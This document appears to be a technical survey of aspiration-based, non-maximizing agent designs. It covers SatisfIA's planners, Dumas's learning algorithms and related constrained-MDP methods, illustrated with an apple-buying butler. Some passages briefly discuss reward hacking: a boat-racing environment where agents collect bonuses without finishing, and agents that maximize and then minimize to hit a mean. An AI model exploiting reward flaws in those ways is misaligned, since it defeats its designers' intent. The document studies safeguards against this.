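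On average, these two aspirations allow the butler 2.17 to 2.83 apples, so it has lost a third of the original leeway. Rescaling both ends would have kept all of it. Dima and colleagues accept the loss because they designed their method for several quantities at once, where rescaling a whole target region can let the average stray outside it. They also describe a variant that cuts off the part that doesn't fit instead of shrinking the whole interval. This keeps more leeway but can produce complicated shapes when there are several quantities, though a single interval is still an interval after cutting.

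An agent can also shrink its action aspirations on purpose. A narrower aspiration is easier to fit into the target, so the free choice can have a higher probability. The price is less freedom later in the episode:

| Aspiration for "walk" | Largest probability of walking | Chance of buying six on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 4] | 3/4 | 0 to 1/3 |
| [3, 3.5] | 6/7 | 0 to 1/6 |
| [3, 3] | 1 | 0 |

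In the last row, the butler walks every day, buys one pack and averages 3 apples, which is within the target. But at the market, its only option is to minimize.

Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that spreads the freedom over the episode. For a single quantity, an agent with T steps left keeps at most a fraction 1 − 1/T of the interval's width. If it keeps the maximum at each of ten steps, the interval loses a tenth of its original width each time and ends as a point. The butler has two steps at home, so it would halve the width, as in the middle row. The guarantee holds however fast the interval shrinks, even if the agent reduces its aspiration to a point at once.

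### Asking for "at least"

A satisficer's goal is also an interval target, one whose upper end is V^max(s₀). For the butler, "at least 2 apples" means [2, 6].

Under the midpoint rule, the butler averages 4 apples for this order. That avoids maximization, but the number depends on the highest achievable expected return, which the household never mentioned. If the market sold a third pack, that return would be 9 and the butler would average 5.5 apples, although the order had not changed.

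With the method of Dima and colleagues, the agent starts out as a satisficer but may not remain one. Suppose the butler takes the bus. The target [2, 6] contains the bus's whole interval, [2, 4], so that interval becomes the action aspiration. Its midpoint, 3, is halfway along the bus's interval, so the next aspiration is centred halfway along the market's interval, at 4.5. It keeps its width of 2, so the butler arrives at the market with the aspiration [3.5, 5.5]. This excludes the maximum of 6, so the butler can buy six apples on at most 5 visits in 6, whereas an ordinary satisficer could buy six every time.

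This drift happens when the next state's feasibility interval is wider than the action's. The market's interval has width 3 and the bus's has width 2, because the late buses, which yield nothing either way, narrow the range of averages. Walking involves no such randomness, so a butler that walks arrives with [3, 6] and may still maximize. The drift is therefore a side effect of randomness in the environment, and a designer who wants to rule out maximization can't rely on it. Setting an upper limit below the maximum would be more direct. A shrinking schedule also lowers the top of the interval, even in deterministic environments.

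If the agent rescaled both ends instead, the bus's [2, 4] would become [3, 6] at the market, and the maximum would remain available. Dima and colleagues mention this as a way to get behaviour like quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random among sufficiently good options instead of taking the best.

### Target probabilities

When the expected return is a probability of success, the lower end of the interval is the smallest probability the user will accept. If the household wants at least a 90 per cent chance that the butler comes home with some apples, however many, the target is [0.9, 1].

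Under the midpoint rule, the butler aims for a 95 per cent chance of success. If it pairs "bus" with "walk", it walks with probability 0.85 and otherwise takes the bus, which gives a success probability of 0.85 + 0.15 · ⅔ = 0.95. Few households would want it to accept a 5 per cent risk of failure when it could always succeed by walking every day. Under the free-choice rule, the butler can walk every day if it prefers walking, or take the bus on up to 30 per cent of days if it prefers the bus, perhaps because the designers consider the bus safer for the robot.

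### More than one quantity

*[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches how to extend the interval algorithm to orders that specify both apples and money. For d quantities, Dima and colleagues' agent balances its free choice with up to d + 1 counteracting actions and finds the probabilities by linear programming. The quantities can also be the probabilities of different events, so a user can ask for at least a 95 per cent chance of one outcome and at most a 1 per cent chance of another, provided that some policy achieves both. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) uses a similar idea for problems with a reward and a cost. The agent carries a target pair of expected reward and expected cost from state to state, and splits it at each step into action probabilities and new target pairs that average out exactly. Each new pair must also respect a limit on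 future costs in the state where the agent arrives, so low costs on one path cannot offset high costs on another.

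## Learning the value estimates from experience

Given the probability that the bus reaches the market, a planner can calculate the bus's interval of [2, 4] before the butler leaves home. Every action value is an average over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. If those probabilities are unknown, the butler has to take the bus many times and estimate the values from the outcomes.

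The 2023 algorithms of Dumas do this with variants of Q-learning, a standard method that Watkins and Dayan described in 1992. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). When action a leads from s to s′ with reward r, it computes an update target

y = r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

and moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (y − Q(s, a)).

Each y reflects a single next state, but likelier states occur more often, so over many updates each state gets the right weight. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it keeps trying every action. If it tries every action often enough and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to Q^max. The table converges to Q^min if a minimum replaces the maximum.

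In large environments, a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which learns from random samples of stored transitions. Dumas developed both tabular and DQN versions and discounted future rewards, but the formulas here omit the discount factor.

### A fixed relative aspiration

The simplest of the 2023 algorithms keeps the same relative aspiration λ in every state. The agent's state aspiration is

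E(s) = (1 − λ) · minₐ Q(s, a) + λ · maxₐ Q(s, a).

The agent picks or mixes actions so that their average value equals this aspiration. In the next state that average will be E(s′), so the update target becomes

y = r + (1 − λ) · minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + λ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary Q-learning, and λ = 0 gives an agent that minimizes expected return. Dumas reports that another intern proved that the table version converges for every λ. It converges for much the same reason as Q-learning. If every estimate is off by at most d, then the minimum, the maximum and any weighted average of the two are also off by at most d. Discounting therefore shrinks the errors from one update to the next. In an environment without cycles, the estimates settle one after another, starting from the end of the episode.

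The difficulty is that λ is not a target return. In a repeated bandit, where the agent has the same options in every round and its choices don't affect later rounds, the expected return does rise linearly with λ. In the two-row orchard, for example, the expected harvest is 2 + 4λ apples a day, so a household that wants 10 apples in two days can set λ to ¾.

When actions affect which state comes next, the relation between λ and the expected return can be curved. In the two-step example, the expected return is 20λ², so the agent needs λ = √½ ≈ 0.71 to get 10, half the maximum. If the agent had to make ten right choices in a row instead of two, the expected return would be 20λ¹⁰. It would then need λ ≈ 0.93 to get 10, and λ = ½ would yield only about 0.02.

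An agent without a model has no such formula, so its designers would have to train it with several values of λ, measure the returns, and repeat this in every new environment. Dumas is certain only that an agent with λ below 1 does not maximize, but the agent might still come so close to maximizing that it exploits flaws in the reward.

### Three functions learned together

To aim for a return directly, the agent has to rescale its aspiration from step to step, and for that it needs an interval for each action. Dumas's next algorithm learns three functions at once. Q(s, a) is the expected return under the agent's own behaviour, and it has an upper companion U and a lower companion L:

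U(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

L(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

U(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a, then the highest-valued action in the next state, and then goes back to its usual behaviour. Unlike Q^max, it assumes only one step of maximizing.

After taking action a, the agent computes a new relative aspiration and applies it to the range of action values in the next state:

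λ′ = (Q(s, a) − L(s, a)) / (U(s, a) − L(s, a))

E(s′) = (1 − λ′) · minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + λ′ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The agent cannot work out U and L from Q, because both contain the unknown transition probabilities. Suppose the butler has learned that the two purchases are worth 3 and 6 and that the bus is worth 2.5. The bus may reach the market two times in three, with the butler averaging 3.75 apples there. It may also get there only every other time, with the butler averaging 5. The value of the bus is 2.5 in both cases, but U is 4 in one and 3 in the other. The agent therefore has to learn the companions separately, from the same transitions:

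y_U = r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

y_L = r + minₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

y_Q = r + (1 − λ*) · minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + λ* · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here λ* = (1 − μ) · λ′ + μ · λ, where λ is the relative aspiration the agent held in s and μ is a smoothing parameter between 0 and 1. With μ = 0 there is no smoothing, and with μ = 1 λ replaces λ′. Dumas added μ to keep the agent from swinging between very low and very high relative aspirations. The smoothing affects only the update target for Q, and the agent still acts on the unsmoothed λ′.

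Dumas warns that learning may be unstable because the three estimates depend on one another. The formulas can also keep a wrong estimate from being corrected. Suppose μ is 0 and the butler has learned the correct companions for the bus, 2 and 4, but its estimate of Q for the bus is still 1. Then λ′ = (1 − 2) / 2 = −½, and the aspiration at the market is 3 − ½ · 3 = 1.5. The update target for the bus averages ⅔ · 1.5 = 1, so the estimate stays at 1, although the butler averages at least two apples however it uses the bus.

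The same happens with any other estimate. If the companions are correct and μ is 0, the average of y_Q is L + λ′ · (U − L), which equals the current Q(s, a) by the definition of λ′. This does no harm as long as the estimate lies between L and U. For example, a butler that estimates the bus's value at 3 will aim for 4.5 apples at the market and actually average 3. But when μ is 0, nothing pulls an estimate that starts outside the interval back into it. A positive μ pulls the estimate towards the point at relative position λ between L and U. In the DQN version, old values of λ and λ′ stored with past transitions also affect the estimate.

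### Two bounding functions

In Dumas's later design, clipping the aspiration to an action's interval replaces the learned Q. The agent learns only two functions, Q⁻ and Q⁺, and does so before it receives a target. One way to get them is to run the fixed-λ algorithm twice, with a low value λ⁻ and a higher value λ⁺. The bounds for states follow from these:

V⁻(s) = (1 − λ⁻) · minₐ Q⁻(s, a) + λ⁻ · maxₐ Q⁻(s, a)

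V⁺(s) = (1 − λ⁺) · minₐ Q⁺(s, a) + λ⁺ · maxₐ Q⁺(s, a)

When a target arrives, the agent clips it to [V⁻(s₀), V⁺(s₀)]. It then proceeds much as in the basic planning algorithm, with these bounds in place of the feasibility intervals. For the butler with λ⁻ = ¼ and λ⁺ = ¾, correct learning gives:

| State or action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Market (state) | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| Home: walk | 3.75 | 5.25 |
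| Home: bus | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Home: stay | 0 | 0 |
| Home (state) | 0.94 | 3.94 |

With these numbers, the butler can take an order for 2.5 apples one day and 3.5 the next without retraining. In the three-function design, Q describes the behaviour of an agent with one target, so a new target requires new training. The bounds also limit extreme behaviour by keeping the butler's aspiration at the market between 3.75 and 5.25, so it buys six apples with a probability between ¼ and ¾. However, they also prevent it from meeting orders below 0.94 or above 3.94.

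Q⁺ and Q⁻ do not depend on each other, so an error in one cannot spread to the other during training. Both can learn from the same stored transitions because their update targets do not depend on how the agent chose the action.

With λ⁻ = 0 and λ⁺ = 1, the bounds are Q^min and Q^max, and the result is a learned version of the 2024 planning algorithm. The post that introduced that algorithm, *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, allows for this in its instruction to "compute (or learn)" the bounds. Dima and colleagues also note in a footnote that their version for several quantities can be adapted to learning. *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* sets out another of SatisfIA's working hypotheses, that designers should hard-code the rule that picks actions and not let it emerge from training. The two-bound design fits this hypothesis because training supplies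 only the numbers that a fixed rule uses.

### A correct ranking is not enough

An aspiring agent needs accurate value estimates, whereas a maximizer can do well with poor ones as long as they identify the best action in each state. Suppose the butler has learned every value at half its true size. A maximizing butler would still walk to the market and buy six apples. A butler with an order for 2.5 apples would believe that walking gives between 1.5 and 3, so it would walk and arrive with an aspiration of 2.5. Because 2.5 is two thirds of the way from 1.5 to 3, it would buy six apples with probability ⅔ and three otherwise, for an average of 5, twice the order.

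A single wrong number can be enough. If the butler has learned an upper value of 3.5 for the bus instead of 4, and everything else correctly, it computes

λ = (2.5 − 2) / (3.5 − 2) = ⅓

and arrives at the market with an aspiration of 3 + ⅓ · 3 = 4. The bus gets there two times in three, so the butler averages ⅔ · 4 ≈ 2.67 apples. Larger errors have larger effects:

| Learned upper value for the bus | λ | Aspiration at the market | Real expected return |
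|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 2.33 |
| 4 (correct) | 0.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.33 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Estimates that are too low move the agent toward maximizing, which the method is meant to avoid. The lower the butler's estimate of what the bus can deliver, the higher the return it aims for once it reaches the market, and in the last row it maximizes. Estimates that start at zero and rise slowly are too low for much of training, at least when returns are positive. The subtraction rule is less sensitive to such errors because it uses the rewards the agent received.

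The induction from the exactness proof shows how errors add up. For the two-bound design, let

δ⁻(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V⁻(s′) ] − Q⁻(s, a)

be the amount by which the learned lower bound violates its own recursion, and define δ⁺ in the same way for the upper bound. A step in which the agent takes action a with relative aspiration λ then shifts the expected return by

(1 − λ) · δ⁻(s, a) + λ · δ⁺(s, a),

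and the total miss is the expected sum of these shifts over the episode. For the bus with an upper value of 3.5, δ⁻ is 0 and δ⁺ is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, which gives ⅓ · 0.5 ≈ 0.17, the gap between 2.5 and 2.67.

The formula is moderately encouraging because Q-learning updates are designed to drive these violations towards zero. But the violations have to be small in every state the agent visits. A violation of 0.1 in the same direction at each of 100 steps shifts the return by 10, even if it never changes which action ranks highest.

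Learning therefore weakens the guarantee. Dima and colleagues contrast their planner with an earlier reinforcement learning method for bringing an agent's expected discounted rewards into a convex set. That method only bounds the distance to the set, and the bounds depend on the number of iterations. The planner meets its target after a fixed number of computational steps, but only because it starts with a model.

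### Aspirations that control exploration

A group at Tokyo Denki University also turns one overall aspiration into an aspiration for each state, with a different aim. Ushida, Kohno and Takahashi, in *Satisficing Reinforcement Learning for Survival*, proposed an early technique for this. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, adapted the approach to deep Q-networks. Their rule is

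E(s) = β · E_G + (1 − β) · maxₐ Q(s, a),

where E_G is the overall target. If R is the agent's recent average return, β is the relative shortfall (E_G − R) / E_G, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the target is 10, the agent has averaged 6 over recent episodes, and the best action in the current state has an estimated value of 8. Then β = 0.4 and the state's aspiration is 0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · 8 = 8.8. No action reaches this level, so the agent explores. Once its average return reaches 10, β falls to 0, the state's aspiration drops to the value of the best action, and the agent largely switches from exploring to exploiting.

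The method also takes into account how often the agent has tried each action. In the group's original bandit algorithm, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

(n(a) / N) · (average reward of a − aspiration),

where n(a) / N is the share of past choices that went to action a. While every action falls short, the second factor is negative, so a small share brings the product closer to zero and favours actions the agent has rarely tried. Once some action exceeds the aspiration, a large share raises its score, and the agent sticks with it.

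This makes the agent a satisficer in Simon's sense. The aspiration determines how long it searches, but the rule doesn't lower the agent's return if it averages 14 against a target of 10. The state aspirations also don't have to average out to the overall target, whereas under rescaling they do.

Tsuboya and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole and on finding a reward at the end of a branching path. It learned faster than a standard deep Q-network on the pole task, and it reached high returns on the path task whether the reward was easy or hard to find. The targets were 195 out of a possible 200 and 1 out of 1, so these tests measure how quickly the agent reaches a near-maximal return, not whether it would stay near a moderate one. *Dual Reinforcement Learning for Satisficing Levels in Target-Oriented Exploration* (Nakamura, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) describes a follow-up method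 that adjusts the goal in steps as the agent learns, like a beginner moving from basic to advanced skills.

### Learned methods since 2025

Dumas's algorithms are now mainly of historical interest. More recent work on learning to reach a requested return has mostly started from decision transformers, which learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. In practice, these models often respond only weakly to the requested return. Two recent papers use learned action values to try to fix this, and they handle errors in those values differently.

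*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Doctor, a system that generates several candidate actions by conditioning a sequence model on returns close to the target. Doctor executes the candidate whose estimated value is closest to the target, then subtracts the reward received to get the next target. If the best candidate's true value is a distance ρ from the target and no estimate is off by more than ε, the chosen action's true value is within ρ + 2ε of the target. One ε accounts for error in the best candidate's estimate, and the other for error in the chosen action's estimate. Generating more candidates can reduce ρ but not ε.

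This bound applies to a single decision. Pei and colleagues expect whole episodes to follow the target more closely as a result, but say they can't guarantee this. A butler using their selection rule could miss its target even with perfect values. In their analysis, each action is valued by its best continuation, so walking is worth 6, the bus 4 and staying at home 0. Given an order for 2.5 apples, the butler would take the bus, because its value is closest to the target. At the market it would buy three apples, again the closest match, and would average 2 apples a day. The basic algorithm avoids such misses by mixing actions with values on either side of the target.

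In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) deal with unreliable value estimates by using only their order. During training, they randomly raise or lower the requested return and penalize the model if a higher request leads it to predict an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower request leads to one with a higher value. They apply no penalty when the order is right, however far apart the values are. The model learns the scale from recorded episodes, which pair actions with actual returns. Because the learned values only have to rank actions correctly, their method partly avoids the problem of the 2023 algorithms.

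Across nine data sets of simulated walking and running robots, their model had a root mean square error of 9 points relative to the requested return, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 21 for a standard decision transformer. This is a clear improvement but still far from an exact match. In both new methods, requesting a return far above anything achievable also makes the agent nearly a maximizer. Yang and Zhang prove this for an idealized version of their model and treat it as an advantage, since users usually want the highest return.

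An agent can also adjust its choice probabilities directly, without action values. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) works through a two-lever bandit where the goal is a set expected number of wins. The learning rule shifts the probability of pulling the left lever to reduce a measure of distance between the outcomes the agent produces and outcomes with the required average. This problem can be solved by hand because there is only one probability to adjust. In a long episode, such a rule would have to adjust the probabilities in every state together.

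## Tests in bandits and gridworlds

The 2023 internship produced the most detailed published tests of aspiration propagation. Dumas ran deep Q-network versions of the learning algorithms in three small environments. These versions used the default fully connected network from Stable Baselines3, an open library of standard reinforcement learning methods.

Dumas scaled the rewards so that the best policy in each environment has a return of 1. A target of 0.4 is therefore 40 per cent of the maximum. Most of the plots show averages over ten training runs, with the expected return in each run estimated from 100 evaluation episodes. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.05, so a miss of 0.2 would be easy to detect. The results appear as plots, and the text gives no error values.

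### The three environments

The repeated bandit lasts a fixed number of rounds. Each option, called an arm, gives a certain average reward plus Gaussian noise, and the agent observes only how many rounds it has played.

Boat racing is a grid version of the game in which an agent collected bonus items instead of finishing the race. The track is a ring of eight tiles, four of them marked with arrows. Moving onto an arrow tile in the arrow's direction earns 3, and any other move loses 1. An agent that goes round the track alternately earns 3 and loses 1, averaging 1 per move. An agent that steps back and forth over a single arrow gets the same average without completing a lap. Dumas measured only the return, so the results don't show whether an agent with a moderate target completed laps or stepped back and forth.

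The third environment is an empty room with a goal in the bottom right corner. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. If it reaches the goal in time, it receives

1 − 0.9 · (steps taken / step limit),

and otherwise it receives nothing. To average 0.5, the agent could arrive after five ninths of the time limit in every episode. It could also go straight to the goal in roughly half of its episodes and stay away in the rest.

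In all three environments, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and only the bandit's rewards are noisy. With correct values, rescaling and subtraction would therefore give the same aspirations, apart from the noise in the bandit. The experiments could thus show the drawback of rescaling when the values are wrong, but not its main advantage.

Dumas's counterexample, in which subtraction averages 12.5 instead of the required 10, would have made a simple additional test. With a hundred evaluation episodes for each rule, the two means would differ by about four standard errors.

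### Fixed relative aspirations

The agents with a fixed λ behaved much as expected. In the bandit, their mean return rose linearly with λ. In boat racing, where each move affects which rewards the agent can reach next, the relation looked quadratic.

The curve for the empty grid also looked quadratic, but it was noisy and dropped at λ = 1, where the algorithm is an ordinary deep Q-network and should get the highest return. Dumas found that the ordinary network was unstable in this environment but did not have time to tune its settings. Poor results in the empty grid are therefore weak evidence against aspirations.

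### Overshooting and unstable training

The version that learns three functions together was unstable when it used rescaling. Dumas attributes this to the start of training, when the learned values are on the wrong scale and rescaling turns them into bad aspirations. As the agent explores less, it gets stuck with a policy that misses the target. Dumas did not test this explanation separately for the three-function version.

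In the bandit, the values were too low, so the agent was too pessimistic about what it could still collect. Dumas changed the update to correct this. If E_R(s′) is the aspiration that rescaling would give, the new rule (without discounting) is

E(s′) = E(s) − Q(s, a) + E_R(s′).

Suppose the agent aims for 6, but the network's estimate for the best arm is only 4. The original rule rescales the 4 and drops the other 2 from the target, while the new rule adds the 2 back. If the agent can find actions whose estimated values average to its aspiration, the extra terms average to zero, so the new rule matches ordinary rescaling in expectation.

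The change removed the pessimism but made agents overshoot their targets. Early in training, almost all value estimates are too low, so the agent carries a large shortfall forward and picks the arms with the highest rewards. In one bandit run, agents with quite different targets all began this way. Later in training, they started to avoid reward towards the end of each episode, and their mean returns eventually fell to roughly the targets.

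An agent can thus behave in extreme ways even when its mean return is close to the target. Suppose a boat-racing episode has 100 moves, so the maximum return is 100, and the target is 40. The agent could maximize its return for 70 moves by racing at full speed, then minimize it for 30 by going against the arrows, for a total of 70 − 30 = 40.

### Mixing rescaling with subtraction

Dumas next introduced a parameter ρ to move gradually between the two rules:

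E(s′) = E(s) − (1 − ρ) · r + ρ · (E_R(s′) − Q(s, a)).

Setting ρ = 0 gives the subtraction rule, and ρ = 1 gives the modified rescaling rule. Dumas tried various combinations of ρ and the smoothing parameter μ, training ten agents for each combination, one per target. The error measure is the square root of the sum of squared gaps between each target and the agent's mean return, adjusted for the number of targets. Agents whose mean returns exactly matched their targets would score 0. Because the measure uses only mean returns, it doesn't penalize widely spread individual returns.

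A small ρ was crucial for a low error, while μ had no predictable effect. Dumas concludes that rescaling needs further refinement.

The formula suggests that any large effect of ρ in these environments comes mostly from errors in the learned values. In a deterministic environment with correct values, E_R(s′) = Q(s, a) − r, so both parts of the rule subtract r and ρ makes no difference. In the bandit, ρ would only determine the extent to which the agent subtracts the arm's average reward instead of the reward it received.

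Under subtraction, an agent that underestimates its prospects may collect too much reward at first, but its aspiration then falls. It can still recover if the environment lets it stop collecting reward or lose some of what it has. This is possible in boat racing, where every move in the wrong direction subtracts 1 from the return, but not in the empty grid, where the only reward comes at the end.

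### Ten times more training

The two-bound version provides the best evidence that inaccurate values were the problem. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and in boat racing, the networks for the lower and upper bounds had settled on their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low. Dumas found that training for 1 million steps instead made no difference to agents that used subtraction, but agents that used rescaling improved enough to match them.

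The networks had therefore learned which actions to prefer much earlier than they learned how much those actions were worth. A maximizer could have stopped training at 100,000 steps, but the aspiring agent with rescaling needed more. Tests at only two points in training don't show how much more. The fact that rescaling matched subtraction doesn't mean that either rule hit every target exactly.

Part of the delay may come from how deep Q-networks learn, although Dumas did not investigate this. The update target uses a second copy of the network, which the algorithm refreshes only at intervals. If the estimates start near zero, each refresh adds roughly one more future reward to them. In a 100-step episode that gives a reward of 1 per step, the estimate for the first state would be only about 20 after 20 refreshes, even if the network learned perfectly in between. The best action might already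 have the highest estimate at that point, even though the estimates are still too low.

### Failure in the empty grid

The two-bound version performed poorly in the empty grid. Dumas suggests that the two networks learn about different parts of the room. The lower-bound agent mostly learns to linger in the top left corner, while the upper-bound agent heads for the exit. Rescaling requires both bounds for the same state, so an agent with a moderate target would often depend on a network that had little training on the states around the agent. Dumas proposes training both networks further on the states that the combined policy visits. Neither the explanation nor the remedy had been tested by the end of the internship.

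Another possible cause is that the reward depends on the number of steps taken, but the observation, as Dumas describes it, encodes only the tiles. With a limit of 100 steps, reaching the goal at step 10 gives 0.91 and reaching it at step 90 gives 0.19, though the room looks the same both times. This hardly matters for a maximizer, which always tries to reach the goal as soon as possible. An agent that may need to arrive late has to know the step count, and the exactness proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its state. Adding the step count to the observation would show whether its absence caused the problem.

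Dumas also tried many other ways to stabilize training, most of which the report does not describe, and says they did not always help much. Dumas concludes that the results show promise in bandits but that the implementation is not stable enough to replace an ordinary maximizing agent. Dumas chose Stable Baselines3 partly so that working versions could later be used in harder environments such as Atari games, and also planned to try other learning algorithms and environments with several agents, some of them maximizers.

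### Demonstrations with a planner

SatisfIA found that planning worked much better than learning, but *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* gives no figures. The comparison is also uneven because the planner had the transition probabilities and the learning agents did not. With a correct model, the theorem already guarantees the expected return, so running the planner mainly tests the code. Experiments could be more informative if they measured how the agent uses its freedom, how much computation it needs, and how well it performs with a wrong model.

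The project's first planning agent is an extension of a library for WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. The agent accepts a target value or interval and selects its actions with a loss function, a weighted sum of penalties whose weights the user can adjust. The documentation by SatisfIA lists these terms, among others:

- the variance of the return;
- the squared distance of the relative aspiration from ½ at each step;
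- "messing potential", the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause from the next state onwards;
- the randomness of the agent's own policy;
- the deviation from a reference policy;
- "power", the squared width of the interval of returns the agent can still reach.

For the apple-shopping butler, the last term would be 9 for walking, 4 for the bus and 0 for staying at home, so a penalty on power would favour staying at home as far as the target allows. The user can also add other safety terms or random noise. The documentation includes a command for running the agent in a small gridworld, but no measured returns or comparison of the penalties.

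The Python code for the 2024 paper, archived on Zenodo, handles several quantities at once. Dima and colleagues demonstrate it with a video of one episode on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the centre and has ten steps. In each step, it can move in one of four directions or stay put. Every cell has two numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the agent receives both when it moves to that cell or stays there. Its target is a square in the plane of the two totals.

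In the video, the agent follows the shrinking schedule that spreads its freedom over the episode. Its aspiration shrinks smoothly from the square to a point inside the original square. The video illustrates this behavior, but one episode cannot test a guarantee about averages.

The paper's only large batch of simulations measured how many trials the planner needs to find its reference policies during preparation. Dima and colleagues used environments with about a million terminal states each and set the target to 5 in every quantity. Each quantity increased by a random amount between 0 and 1 in each of ten steps, so an agent acting at random would get a total of 5 on average. A target near the edge of the reachable region could need more trials, because few policies lie beyond it. The simulations did not compare the agent's returns with its target.

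The same paper briefly returns to learning and reports "preliminary results" suggesting that reinforcement learning can approximate the reference values of one quantity. This is more optimistic than the 2023 report's conclusion, but the paper includes no figures to support it.

### Testing since 2024

SatisfIA does not appear to have published further test results since the August 2024 paper. Its project page lists about 15 volunteers, several of whom work on deep or reinforcement learning. The page describes plans to simulate agents in AI safety gridworlds and provide "numerical evidence", and it still presents documented software and papers as future outcomes.

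The team's forum sequence, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, contained five posts as of January 2026. In the third, the team said the next post would introduce simple environments for testing the safety criteria, but the posts that follow are an outlook on complex tasks and an appendix on the damage from misaligned optimization. The published experiments also don't directly compare an aspiring agent with a maximizer that receives the same faulty reward, using a separate measure of what their designers wanted. Boat racing would be a natural first test, since counting completed laps would distinguish an agent that races from one that moves back and forth over an arrow.

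## Constrained planners that pass a budget down the tree

Researchers were steering expected totals to chosen values long before SatisfIA began. They usually model the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximizes its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost under a limit. For example, a robot might have to collect as much gold as possible from a maze while keeping its chance of falling into a trap below 15 per cent.

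An exact target is equivalent to a lower and an upper limit with the same value, since an expected return that is at least 2.5 and at most 2.5 equals 2.5. A single upper limit on cost often works like an exact target too, because an agent that can earn more reward by incurring more cost will use its whole budget.

### A linear program for 2.5 apples

For small environments, the standard method uses *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure x(s, a) is the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s. Without cycles, the agent visits each state at most once, so x(s, a) is the probability that it takes a in s during an episode. If r̄(s, a) is the average reward for taking a in s, the expected return is the sum of x(s, a) · r̄(s, a) over all state-action pairs.

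The numbers x(s, a) have to fit together, because the agent must leave every non-terminal state as often as it enters it. A policy with expected return E therefore corresponds to a solution of these linear conditions:

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Σₐ x(s₀, a) = 1

Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s, a) for every other non-terminal state s′

Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · r̄(s, a) = E

A linear programming solver can find a solution, or the best one for any additional linear objective. The agent then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′). *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* applied linear programming to similar problems in the early 1960s. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) describes which occupancy measures are achievable and reduces the constrained problem to a linear program.

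For the apple-shopping butler with a target of 2.5, the conditions are

x(walk) + x(bus) + x(stay) = 1

x(buy 3) + x(buy 6) = x(walk) + ⅔ · x(bus)

3 · x(buy 3) + 6 · x(buy 6) = 2.5

These three equations have five unknowns and many solutions. The solutions form a polygon with five corners, which contains the occupancy measure of every policy that averages 2.5 apples. The last column of the table assumes that walking causes two units of wear on the robot's joints, taking the bus causes one, and staying at home causes none.

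| At home | At the market | Variance of the return | Expected wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 1/6, walk 5/6 | Buy 3 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Walk 1/2, bus 1/2 | Buy 3 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Bus | Buy 3 (3/4), buy 6 (1/4) | 4.25 | 1 |
| Stay 3/8, bus 5/8 | Buy 6 | 8.75 | 0.625 |
| Stay 7/12, walk 5/12 | Buy 6 | 8.75 | 0.83 |

The basic algorithm can produce the policies in the first and third rows, or a mixture of them if it draws its candidates at random. The linear program allows all five. If the designer adds minimizing wear as a secondary objective, the program selects the fourth row, where the butler never walks and buys six apples whenever the bus arrives in time. The expected return is still exactly 2.5, but this policy is one of the two with the highest variance.

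Occupancy measures also explain why an agent doesn't strictly need to remember its aspiration. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that dividing any policy's occupancy measure as described above gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, even if the original policy uses memory. For the forgetful butler with a target of 3.5, this division gives the 0.4 probability of buying six apples. Dima and colleagues use the same fact to prove which expected returns are reachable.

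### Why one random choice is enough

In each of the five corner solutions, the butler randomizes in only one state. This is because a corner solution of a linear program has at most as many non-zero variables as equations. There is one equation for each state the butler can visit, plus one for the target. Each visited state has at least one action with positive x(s, a), which leaves at most one extra action across all states.

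A planner can also find such a policy directly by starting with a deterministic minimizing policy and switching the states one at a time to the actions of a maximizing policy. The expected return starts at V^min(s₀) and ends at V^max(s₀), so one of the switches must reach or cross the target. The agent then randomizes only in that state, between the old and new actions. Under the minimizing policy, the butler stays at home and would buy three apples at the market. Switching "stay" to "walk" raises the expected return from 0 to 3, which crosses the target of 2.5, so the butler walks with probability 5/6. If the planner switches the market first, the return stays at 0, and the later switch at home raises it from 0 to 6. The butler then walks with probability 5/12 and buys six apples if it does.

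The planner can find the right switch by bisection. With a million states, this takes about 20 policy evaluations, so hitting a single expected return exactly is not hard when the model is known and small enough to work through.

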